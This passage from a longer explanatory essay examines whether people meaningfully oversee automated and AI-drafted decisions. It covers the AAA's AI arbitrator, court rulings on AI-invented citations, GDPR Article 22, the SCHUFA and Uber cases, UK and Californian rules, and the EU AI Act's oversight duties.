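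For other questions, no later event can show whether the answer was right. Van Terheyden's blood test showed a deficiency, but whether the test was medically necessary depended on what his doctor had reason to suspect beforehand, so a normal result would not have made it unnecessary. Whether a pay cut was unreasonable is the same kind of question.

For such cases, an agency could ask several experts to decide the same file independently, without showing them the software's answer or the original decision. If they agree with one another but not with the reviewer, something is probably wrong with the review, although experts with the same training can share the same mistake. If they disagree among themselves, as the Houston magistrates often did about bail, the agency learns that the outcome depends on who gets the file, but not which expert is right.

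## AI drafts the ruling and a person signs it

An arbitrator who uses the American Arbitration Association's AI system sees the software's draft ruling before deciding, unlike an expert who decides a file independently. Arbitration is a private alternative to a court case, in which both sides agree in advance to accept an arbitrator's decision, called an award. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the system opened on 3 November 2025. It takes two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone.

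### One dispute from filing to award

Suppose a roofing firm claims $60,000 from a building contractor, including $15,000 for extra work. The contractor replies that the contract required written approval for extras and that nobody gave it. The firm has an email from the site manager telling it to go ahead.

Both firms must agree to use the system. If either refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), they consent to have the AI "make a preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator reviews, validates and finalises.

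Each firm then files its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the next steps. The software summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and each side can correct the summaries. It then writes an overview of the case with the key issues and a timeline, and both sides can add comments for the arbitrator. The parties see nothing more until the award. The arbitrator edits the software's summaries of the key issues and gives feedback on its analysis of each one. The software then drafts an award, which the arbitrator reviews, revises where necessary and issues.

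On its web page, the association describes the software as mainly a tool for analysis and summaries, and insists that only the human decides. But its technology chief, Diana Didia, said before the launch that "the AI is issuing an award" which the human validates and signs, according to LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025). Didia's description and the rules match the actual steps better, because the software proposes who should win.

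### Results so far

The American Arbitration Association built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), they trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. Software can learn from past awards how arbitrators reason, but not whether they were right, because courts seldom re-examine an arbitrator's view of the facts or the law. A draft could therefore closely resemble a human award and repeat a mistake that many arbitrators make.

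The association says the system resolves disputes 20 to 25 percent faster and cuts costs by at least 35 percent. It calls these figures "early results", but the system had not issued its first award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* attributes the figures to the association's early testing, so they probably don't describe finished disputes.

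LawNext also reported that arbitrators in the tests went through case materials 30 to 50 percent faster and remained confident in the outcomes. But a well-organised summary can make a reader confident even if it leaves out something important. The association's page doesn't include the number of cases or any measure of accuracy, such as how often an arbitrator working without the software would reach the same result.

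Quinn Emanuel attributes the slow start partly to the need for both sides to agree. The association had planned to add other types of dispute during 2026, but a lawyer's article in late September still described the system as handling low-value construction disputes. Courts had no award to review before March, and in late May KJK's *AAA ICDR Introduces an AI Arbitrator* (2026) called the enforceability of such awards largely untested.

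The association has also introduced a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same software to predict an outcome from one side's submission and is meant to help lawyers assess a case before filing. A party might also use it to rewrite its arguments until the software predicts a win. If the arbitrator then relied heavily on the software's draft, the party would keep that advantage in the final ruling.

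### Starting from a finished draft

Proposals to automate easy cases leave most decisions without a human reviewer. Here an arbitrator reviews every award, so the process doesn't depend on the software to recognise which cases are hard. There is also no award until the arbitrator signs it. But the arbitrator starts with a complete answer, including the reasons, whereas a reviewer who is referred a case still has to work out the answer.

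The danger is anchoring, as with the risk scores in *Loomis*. A draft award can sway a reader in more ways than a score can, because it also determines which issues seem to matter and which documents the reader considers. The arbitrator may ask whether the draft is acceptable without asking what they would have decided. In UNSW's *Judging AI use in our courts and tribunals*, legal academics warn that judges could become passive and lose their skills even if they only edit AI drafts.

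That warning is expert opinion, and the bail research supports it only indirectly. Bail judges who followed a recommendation in close cases may have done so partly to avoid blame, and a draft with reasons gives a reader more to disagree with than a recommendation alone. The association could measure the draft's effect by giving the same files to two randomly assigned groups of arbitrators, including the draft for only one group, and comparing their awards.

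### Finding what the draft leaves out

Suppose the software takes the site manager's email to be about scheduling, and the draft concludes that nobody approved the extra work. Each cited document supports the sentence that cites it, so an arbitrator who checks all the citations will find nothing wrong, and the roofer will lose $15,000.

To notice the omission, the arbitrator would have to read both firms' arguments and the exhibits the draft does not mention, which is much of the reading the software was supposed to save. A quicker method is to list every argument and document each side relies on and look for each one in the draft. This would catch the missing email if the roofer had pointed it out, but not if it was in an exhibit that neither side discussed.

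The parties' check is the best safeguard in the design, because the roofer knows about the email and has $15,000 at stake. If the summary omits or misdescribes the email, the roofer can say so. But if the summary is accurate and the software ignores the email in its later analysis, only the arbitrator can notice before the award becomes binding. The association could let both sides see the draft and point out any argument or document it doesn't address. Losing parties would be tempted to reargue the whole case, so the association would have to limit what they may comment on.

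An arbitrator could also write down a provisional answer to each issue before opening the software's analysis, as the Swedish radiologists were told to look at each scan before switching on the software's marks. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know in each case whether the arbitrator confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. The provisional answers would also show whether the arbitrator had agreed with the draft independently or changed their mind after reading it.

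### *FJL v TGO* and the invented case

If someone signs an AI-drafted ruling without examining it, the losing side may argue that the software decided the case. A judge of the High Court of South Africa considered that argument in *FJL v TGO* (2026) but did not have to rule on it.

A divorced father had agreed to pay for his two children's private schooling. In November 2025 he asked the High Court in Johannesburg to let him move them to a public school. An acting judge, a lawyer serving temporarily on the bench, refused and ordered that the children stay where they were. The father tried to appeal, which would normally have suspended the order. In March 2026 the acting judge ruled that the order would apply in the meantime, and the father challenged that ruling before a panel of three judges.

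Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers gave the panel a list of errors in the March ruling. The ruling gave the wrong citation for some real cases, and some of its quotations came partly from other cases. The acting judge had also cited a case that did not exist, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, in five paragraphs. Both sides accepted the list, and a senior law librarian confirmed it. The ruling credited some of the references to the mother's junior barrister, but the father's lawyers agreed that she had not supplied them.

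On 31 July 2026 all three judges upheld the order, and the children stayed at their school. Judges Wright and Mahosi considered the order correct and declined to discuss AI. Lawyers for both parents had accepted that the errors did not make the order void.

The third judge, Ingrid Opperman, wrote separately. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but made no finding because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to respond. If she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have found a breach of the constitutional right to a fair hearing before a court. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* points out that this remark does not bind later courts. Neither of the other judges joined it, and Opperman did not find that a machine had made the decision.

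Opperman reasoned that people must be able to find and check the law that a court applies to them, which they can't do if the cited case doesn't exist. A judgment must also express the judge's own considered view, because having to give reasons restrains arbitrary decisions. She surveyed the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and the United States and found that courts generally accept AI for research, summaries and help with drafting if the judge verifies the results. She found no reported case there in which a judge had expressly handed the reasoning or the outcome to AI. In her view, an invented case is more serious in a ruling than in a lawyer's argument, because no opponent checks a judge's sources in the usual way.

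### When courts set such rulings aside

Opperman decided the question again using real authorities and reached the same result. Earlier that month, India's Supreme Court had set a stricter rule. In a passage she quotes, it declared that a decision based on fake, AI-generated precedents is no decision at all, and that courts must set it aside even if the fake material had no effect on the outcome. That rule gives judges a stronger reason to check their sources. In Johannesburg, however, it could have reopened the dispute over the children's schooling in the middle of the year, even though all three judges considered the order right.

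In April 2026 a court in Quebec annulled an arbitrator's award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), an AI tool had invented every legal citation in the award, and this was the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2026) explains that the court relied on the principle that whoever decides a case must hear it. The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator’s use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* describes the legal question as whether the arbitrator had followed the procedure the parties chose.

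In Quebec, false citations revealed that an AI tool had been used, and in Johannesburg they led Opperman to suspect the same. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI when there are no such obvious errors. As AI tools get better at citing real cases, a ruling that nobody checked will become harder to distinguish from one that a judge checked carefully.

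### The assistant who drafted an award

South African courts had already dealt with a similar complaint about a human assistant. In 1999 Peter Reynolds, an attorney with about forty years' experience, arbitrated a dispute over the price of a business. Both sides agreed that he would have a paid assistant but did not specify the assistant's tasks. After the sellers lost, they learned from the fee records that the assistant, Dario Milo, had written the first draft of the award, and they argued that the decision was really Milo's.

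In *Total Support Management v Diversified Health Systems* (2002), the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa rejected the sellers' complaint. An arbitrator may not delegate the decision, and the test is whether he "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". Reynolds, the arbitrator, had discussed the case with Milo throughout and had told him what he intended to decide before Milo began to write. Reynolds then spent 15 hours considering the draft, discussing it with Milo and substantially rewriting it. The sellers had no evidence to contradict Reynolds's account.

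The award also overlooked one of the sellers' arguments. The contract set three alternative conditions for one of the payments, and one of them concerned earnings targets. Reynolds wrote that neither side relied on that condition. In fact, the sellers had argued in writing that the buyer had failed to prove the targets were missed, and their lawyers had read the argument out to him. The court thought that without this mistake he would presumably have rejected the buyer's defence to paying about 1.8 million rand in interest that it admitted owing. But an arbitrator's honest mistake is not misconduct, so the award stood and the sellers had no remedy. The court did not say whether the mistake began in Milo's draft, but Reynolds did not correct it in 15 hours of work.

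### Whether software is like an assistant

In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026), now a partner at Webber Wentzel, compares his old job with AI drafting. He expects courts to set aside an award if the arbitrator effectively let an AI tool decide, but thinks parties may give AI a larger role if they know what they are agreeing to. The American association has a stronger case on consent than Reynolds had, because its rules disclose that the AI makes a preliminary decision. Consent may still not be enough everywhere. The 2002 court allowed parties to agree on what an assistant does, but held that "in no circumstances" may the assistant take over the decision.

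A bigger difference is the order of the work. Reynolds formed a view before Milo wrote it up, whereas with the AI arbitrator, the software analyses the issues first and the human arbitrator responds. Reynolds could show that the decision was his because he had reached it before the draft existed. An arbitrator who learns the proposed answer from the software can only point to the changes they made, and if they made none, they have little evidence that the decision was theirs. Writing down a provisional view before seeing the software's analysis would give an arbitrator the kind of evidence that Reynolds had.

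AI and human assistants can also make different mistakes. Webber Wentzel argues that AI fabrications look like law, so a judge's usual ways of noticing an error don't work. A human assistant can also misread a case convincingly, but an arbitrator who works with one for months learns where they are weak. A flaw in shared software could affect every case on the platform, whereas a misunderstanding by Milo could spoil one award. But the association can test its software on hundreds of old disputes and correct a fault for everyone, which nobody can do with a trainee.

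In *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, Meliniotis (2026) asks whether English law should enforce construction decisions made by a fully autonomous AI. He argues that adjudication is a human practice of responsible judgment, an objection that better software would not answer. The American system is not fully autonomous, but it meets this objection only if the arbitrator actually judges the case.

A British tax judge, Christopher McNall, gave AI a much smaller role in 2025. He was deciding a request for documents on written submissions alone, and nobody's honesty was in question. Norton Rose Fulbright reports that he used AI to summarise the papers, treated the summaries as a first draft and checked that they were accurate. He did not use it for legal research, and he told the parties that he had weighed the arguments himself. This is closer to the help Opperman would accept than a system that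 also proposes the result.

### What the signature has to mean

The signatures on Cigna's refusals showed only that a doctor had clicked. An arbitrator can fairly be held responsible for an award they sign only if they have read the evidence on each disputed issue and then reached a view on it. They should also be able to defend that view without consulting the draft. In the roofer's case, the arbitrator should be able to explain why the site manager's email did or did not count as written approval. An arbitrator who has never seen the email can't do that, however carefully they have edited the draft.

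Courts have few ways to check whether this happened. Webber Wentzel explains that South African judges' deliberations are confidential and that courts presume judges keep their oath unless there is strong evidence otherwise. Under their guidance, judges in England and Wales generally need not describe their preparatory work, including any use of AI, and judges in New Zealand need not disclose using a chatbot. But Council of Europe guidelines from December 2025 say parties have a right to know which parts of a ruling AI helped to produce. According to press reports, a draft South African policy would require judges to name the tool and what it contributed.

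The losing side would learn from disclosure that software had a part in the ruling, but not whether the judge thought about the result. Work records are better evidence, but they can easily mislead. The sellers took the hours in Reynolds's fee schedules as proof that Milo had decided the case, while the court took the same hours as support for Reynolds. If the American association kept each AI analysis, the arbitrator's comments on it and every version of the award, a court could see what the arbitrator had changed and when.

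Someone must also be able to act on what such records show. Opperman wrote that she intended to send her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers, to investigate. She noted that it is easy not to reappoint an acting judge who performs badly, but that this imposes no sanction and puts no finding on the public record. Arbitrators are even harder to hold to account, because their awards are usually private and courts rarely correct their mistakes. A careless arbitrator mainly risks getting fewer appointments. Parties who never see the software's draft will struggle to show that the arbitrator simply signed it.

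## Laws that ask whether a person was really involved

Under European data protection law, some of a person's rights depend on whether a human took a real part in a decision about them or only signed it. France adopted an early version of this rule in 1978, when it barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour solely by automated processing. The EU extended the idea to other kinds of decision in 1995, and since 2018 the rule has been in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

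### What Article 22 restricts

As Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making*, Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

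An organisation may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. A benefits agency would normally need a law that authorises its automated decisions, and that law must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

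People also have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU held that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret must put the claim to a regulator or court rather than refuse to answer. Eric Loomis had no such right in Wisconsin, where the company behind COMPAS could keep its method secret.

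EU regulators wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than a token review. On their reading, an organisation cannot escape the rules on "solely" automated decisions just by adding a signature. Courts have since had to decide what involvement meets that standard.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

A German lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

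The court reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal properly. SCHUFA knew how it had produced the score but would not count as having made a decision, and the lender that made the decision could not explain the score. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it protects people even if they never object.

Article 22 therefore still covers the score when a bank employee formally makes the decision but nearly always follows the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply. A loan officer who studies bank statements and lends to a third of applicants with low scores is probably not drawing strongly on the score, but many lenders fall between that officer and one who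 always follows it.

### Why Uber's human check failed

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in closing some drivers' accounts. The drivers, from Britain and Portugal, had sued over the closures, which Uber based on alleged fraud. Uber replied that software had only flagged the drivers, and that staff on a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not established that the reviewers spoke to the drivers, or what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had.

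Uber had to prove its review was real, which mattered because a driver who receives a standard message cannot find out what happened inside the company.

In a separate case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automatically blocking drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, in decisions that it said involved no person. Uber blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently if their ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The complaint came from 171 drivers in France. The French regulator, CNIL, helped with the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) cites a "complete absence of human intervention".

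Uber has stopped the practice but is appealing. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told Reuters the company's policies include human reviews. If Uber can show that staff looked at some of these accounts, the dispute may depend, as the earlier one did, on what the staff did in those reviews. The Dutch regulator wrote in draft guidance from 2025 that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use that authority when a case calls for it.

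### The EU's unfinished reform

Article 22 has not changed, although in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus package. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) describes the proposal as replacing an individual right with a list of conditions for allowing automated decisions. The new text would also have stated that an organisation may automate a decision even if a person could have taken it.

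EU governments seem to have resisted the changes to Article 22. An early compromise draft in the Council, where they negotiate, appeared to drop them, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It still has to reach a deal with the European Parliament, as White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so the 2018 wording remains the law.

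### The British replacement

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. The old rule banned significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions. The new articles generally allow such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, describes the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

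Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one taken without meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's health, reliability or behaviour. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

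Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about such decisions and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22B keeps a general ban on such decisions when they use sensitive data, with two exceptions. The first applies when the person has explicitly consented to all the processing behind the decision. The second applies when there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

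In practice, for most people, the organisation no longer needs a special reason to make a decision without human involvement, so more depends on whether the people affected object. Many won't know they can. A survey by the Dutch regulator found that nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention. In Michigan, too, few of the people wrongly accused of fraud appealed.

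The SCHUFA ruling is also less certain to apply in Britain, because UK courts may consider EU judgments made after Brexit but need not follow them, and the wording of the UK law is now different. The instruction to consider profiling still gives them a reason to reach a similar result, because a decision that follows a score almost automatically is reached largely by profiling.

### Separate rules for the police

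Police forces and other law enforcement bodies have their own version of these rules, in sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. The test of meaningful human involvement is the same, but a decision is significant only if its effect is adverse. If software alone sorted suspects into high and low risk and the high-risk group faced tighter bail conditions, only that group would get the safeguards. A suspect wrongly rated low-risk could not use them to contest the rating, and neither could anyone that suspect later attacked.

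A police force can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation or public security. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Suppose software flags a payment as suspected money laundering and restricts an account, and telling the owner would warn a suspect. Someone must review the decision without being asked. In that one respect the owner is better protected than an ordinary benefit claimant, who gets a human review only on request. But the owner can't put their case, so the reviewer may miss an innocent explanation.

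Both sets of rules let a government minister decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, whether certain kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. A minister could use this power to rule out signing decisions in bulk, or to declare that a quick glance is enough.

### What the regulator expects of a reviewer

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. The final version does not appear to be out yet, since the ICO's 13 November report on advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still lists the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is due to follow, and the ICO collected evidence on AI agents for it until 20 November, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*.

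Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*, a law firm's summary, sets out what the draft requires of a reviewer:

- They examine the decision before the organisation applies it to the person.
- They have the power to change the outcome.
- Their training lets them understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks.
- They take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

A person has to be involved in every decision, and occasional spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also record when and how the person was involved. Under this test, a reviewer who acts only after a complaint does not change the status of the original decision. Neither does the system's designer, whose work came before there was a real case to consider.

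The draft guidance defines "decision" broadly but leaves out systems that apply a rule people have already set, such as a till that accepts only some types of payment card. A benefits agency might argue that this exception covers its fixed-rule software. Michigan's MiDAS also followed fixed rules, but it labelled people as having lied because a form went unanswered, which goes well beyond checking a card against a list. The ICO also states that a system can fall under the rules without using AI or complex algorithms. The final guidance would be more useful with a benefits example, since public bodies have the most to gain from the exception.

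### One agency and 10,000 claims

Suppose a British agency pays heating grants to people on low incomes. It receives 10,000 claims a year. Software decides 9,000 of them and refers the other 1,000 to caseworkers, who see its recommendation and make the decision.

The law covers all 9,000 claimants, including those who succeed, because a grant or refusal has a legal effect and nobody takes part in the decision. The agency must tell them that software decided their claim and let them put their case, reach a person and contest the result. Having staff re-examine a random sample of the automatic decisions would not change the claimants' legal position.

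Suppose 600 of the 9,000 claims mention an illness that makes a warm home essential. If the software uses that information, the agency needs either explicit consent, or both a law and a substantial public interest that support the automated decision. Otherwise, it must send all 600 to a caseworker, which would raise the referral rate from 10 to 16 percent.

The 1,000 referred claimants fall outside Articles 22A to 22D if caseworkers examine each claim properly. They then have no right under those articles to an explanation or a challenge, though they keep any ordinary right of appeal and general data protection rights, such as the right to have false information corrected. This is odd because theirs are the claims the software flagged as unclear, and even a careful caseworker can get an unclear claim wrong.

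Suppose the caseworkers accept 980 of the 1,000 recommendations. That alone does not make the decisions solely automated, but the agency would need evidence that the caseworkers had really checked the claims. In 2019 the ICO warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). If the caseworkers only clicked "accept", all 10,000 claimants should have had the safeguards, and the agency broke the law in the 1,000 cases where it thought a human signature made them unnecessary.

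Whether a person was really involved can also differ from one claim to the next. One caseworker may spend 20 minutes on each file while a colleague approves 50 in an hour without opening them. The rules on automated decisions then cover only the colleague's claimants, but the agency may not know which claimants those are. Offering the safeguards to everyone would be safer. The ICO's draft recommends this where a decision, such as freezing a bank account, affects some people significantly and others hardly at all, and the organisation cannot reliably tell them apart. The same reasoning applies here, and it costs little to include everyone if the agency already has an appeals process.

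An EU agency with the same arrangement would need a law authorising the 9,000 automatic decisions. The SCHUFA ruling would also make the 980 recommendations its caseworkers accepted riskier, because a claimant could argue that the recommendation was itself the decision. But SCHUFA was a separate company from the lender, and the court was concerned that the lender could not explain the score. An agency can explain software it runs itself, so a court might be less ready to treat the recommendation and the caseworker's decision as two separate acts.

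### Where a person decides on the software's advice

Most organisations would say their decisions are like the 1,000 referred claims. According to the ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), only 1 percent of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024, and many describe their systems as "decision support" instead. The assessment also cites a government survey in which 84 percent of organisations using AI said they check its output, and 67 percent said they check it significantly.

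Employers' descriptions of human involvement in hiring are not very reliable. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026. Many said their tools only supported human recruiters, but the evidence often showed no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy. A better test of involvement would bring those employers under the rules, but it would not help a job applicant whose recruiter considers the application carefully and is still swayed by a misleading score.

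One argument is that an older duty already covers public bodies where these laws do not. In 1976 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against an education secretary who had ordered Tameside council to go ahead with a school reorganisation that its newly elected majority opposed. Lord Diplock wrote that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lawyers call this the Tameside duty. It applies to public decisions however much software is involved, so an agency cannot avoid it by adding a person to the process.

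The duty also covers a failure that the test of meaningful involvement misses. Imagine that the Colorado worker who quit after a pay cut had claimed benefit in Britain, under similar rules. Software recommends refusal because nothing shows that the worker objected to the cut. A trained caseworker with full authority reads the whole file, thinks it over and agrees. The caseworker's involvement meets all the ICO's criteria for being meaningful. But she did not phone the worker, and a court could find that no reasonable official would have decided without calling.

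The same reasoning can extend to the software. Arguably, a caseworker who relies on a risk score needs to know what it leaves out, and an agency that buys a scoring tool needs to ask how often it is wrong about people like the claimant. Part of the 2020 facial recognition ruling against South Wales Police was similar, although that part rested on equality law.

The duty offers claimants limited protection. Courts largely let the public body decide how far to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought its inquiries sufficient. Claimants must apply for judicial review promptly, and normally within three months at most, and winning usually means only that the public body has to decide again. Where a tribunal can hear an appeal on the facts, appealing is generally better. Claimants also need to know that software played a part. Central government must publish details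 of tools that significantly influence its decisions, and the register listed more than 100 systems by November 2025, but claimants cannot learn from an entry whether a tool affected their own claim.

The Tameside duty does not bind private lenders or employers. The gap remains for them unless another law covers it, such as discrimination law or, in the EU, the AI Act's rules on human oversight.

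### California's rule on discipline and dismissal

California has legislated for employment decisions that are mostly but not entirely automated. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The statute, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person cannot, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision.

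British law applies its safeguards only when a decision is solely automated. The Californian rules on corroboration and notice apply even when a manager takes a real part, if the employer relied "primarily" on the software. The statute does not define that word, so employers will be tempted to claim that they relied mainly on the manager's judgment. But in enforcement proceedings over these duties, once someone has shown that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

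Suppose warehouse software recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner recorded no activity for 40 minutes on each of three shifts. Her manager has to corroborate this, and may use performance reviews, her personnel file or interviews with witnesses. The statute also lets the manager use the data that produced the output, so the manager could open the scanner log, see the same three gaps and confirm the dismissal. If the scanner was faulty, the log would contain the same error. Nothing requires the manager to ask the worker what happened, although the Amsterdam court thought it relevant whether Uber's staff had spoken to the drivers.

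CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks the bill's changes, shows that earlier, broader versions covered "deactivation" as well as dismissal, gave workers a copy of up to 12 months of their data, and at one stage let them sue for damages. The final law refers to employees throughout, so it probably does little for app drivers, whom California generally treats as independent contractors. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. A union can agree to waive the law if its contract protects workers from algorithmic management in another way.

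The dismissed warehouse worker would at least receive a written notice without having to ask. The notice must state that her employer relied primarily on software, that a person reviewed and corroborated the output, and whom she can contact. She can then request a description of her own data, which might show that her scanner had stopped working, but the law does not require her employer to reopen the decision.

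## The EU AI Act's duty of effective oversight, and the case against relying on it

Data protection law gives people safeguards when nobody really took part in a decision about them. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also covers systems whose advice a person weighs before deciding. The Act requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively while it is running if its use is classed as high-risk, such as assessing borrowers, job applicants or benefit claimants. This duty does not apply yet. Green argues that rules of this kind rest on a mistaken belief about what overseers can do.

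### What the developer must make possible

Article 14 sets out the developer's duties, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The developer must design the system so that human oversight can prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It can build the means into the software, specify measures for the organisation that will use it, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

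- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan to a self-employed plumber. To interpret the risk score, the loan officer needs to know what it measures, and she can allow for its limits only if the developer has told the bank that the training data included few self-employed people. She also needs to be able to approve the loan anyway. The developer can supply all of this, but the requirement on automation bias is weaker, because knowing about a bias does not remove it. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

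Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate, even though a false match can do the most harm when these authorities act on it.

Baum and Laux distinguish this duty from the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, which lawyers commonly read as requiring a person to contribute to each decision. Oversight under Article 14 is corrective, and the overseer must be prepared and able to intervene. The loan officer may have both roles, since she uses the score to decide each application and is also supposed to notice when the score goes wrong. Baum and Laux think designers must treat this overlap as a problem to solve. A colleague who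 reviews the logs every Friday could spot a fault that the loan officer has got used to, but only later applicants would benefit.

### What the organisation using it must do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and it must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must tell the developer and the regulator and suspend use. It must also tell people that it is using such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

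The article lets the organisation arrange its own staff and sets no maximum caseload. A regulator could reasonably argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read the file, but this is not explicit in the text. The organisation must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is short for decisions that people discover late. Michigan began re-examining its fraud findings in 2016, when some were more than two years old.

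The Act probably would not have covered Michigan's software. Its definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, regardless of how much harm those rules cause.

### Judges and arbitrators

Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows AI to support judges but not to replace them: "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Systems are high-risk if they help judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or if they do the same for arbitrators and similar bodies whose rulings have legal effects. The American Arbitration Association's software would therefore be high-risk if the association used it for such rulings in the EU.

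In examples on its *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page, the European Commission classifies software that drafts judgments as high-risk, even for small claims, along with software that analyses the facts of a case to select precedents. Software that transcribes hearings or assigns cases by workload is not high-risk. A tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual questions the draft does not address is exempt if it does not suggest answers. Such a tool could warn an arbitrator about an overlooked email without proposing who should win.

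The Commission also leaves out software that searches the evidence and builds a timeline without evaluating that evidence. This distinction is hard to maintain, because choosing which events to include involves judging what matters. A judge who trusts an incomplete timeline may never look for the evidence it omits.

### When the duties apply

The oversight duties for the uses listed in the Act were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

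| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system for a listed use, such as credit, hiring, benefits or courts | From 2 December 2027 |
| New system in a regulated product, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older system in private use | Only after a significant change to its design |
| Older system intended for public authorities | After a significant change, or by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

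A private lender can therefore keep an older system indefinitely without meeting these duties, as long as nobody significantly changes its design. The developer can even keep selling new copies, because the cutoff depends on when the first unit of the model reached the market. This gives developers a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid substantial redesigns afterwards, including ones that would make oversight easier.

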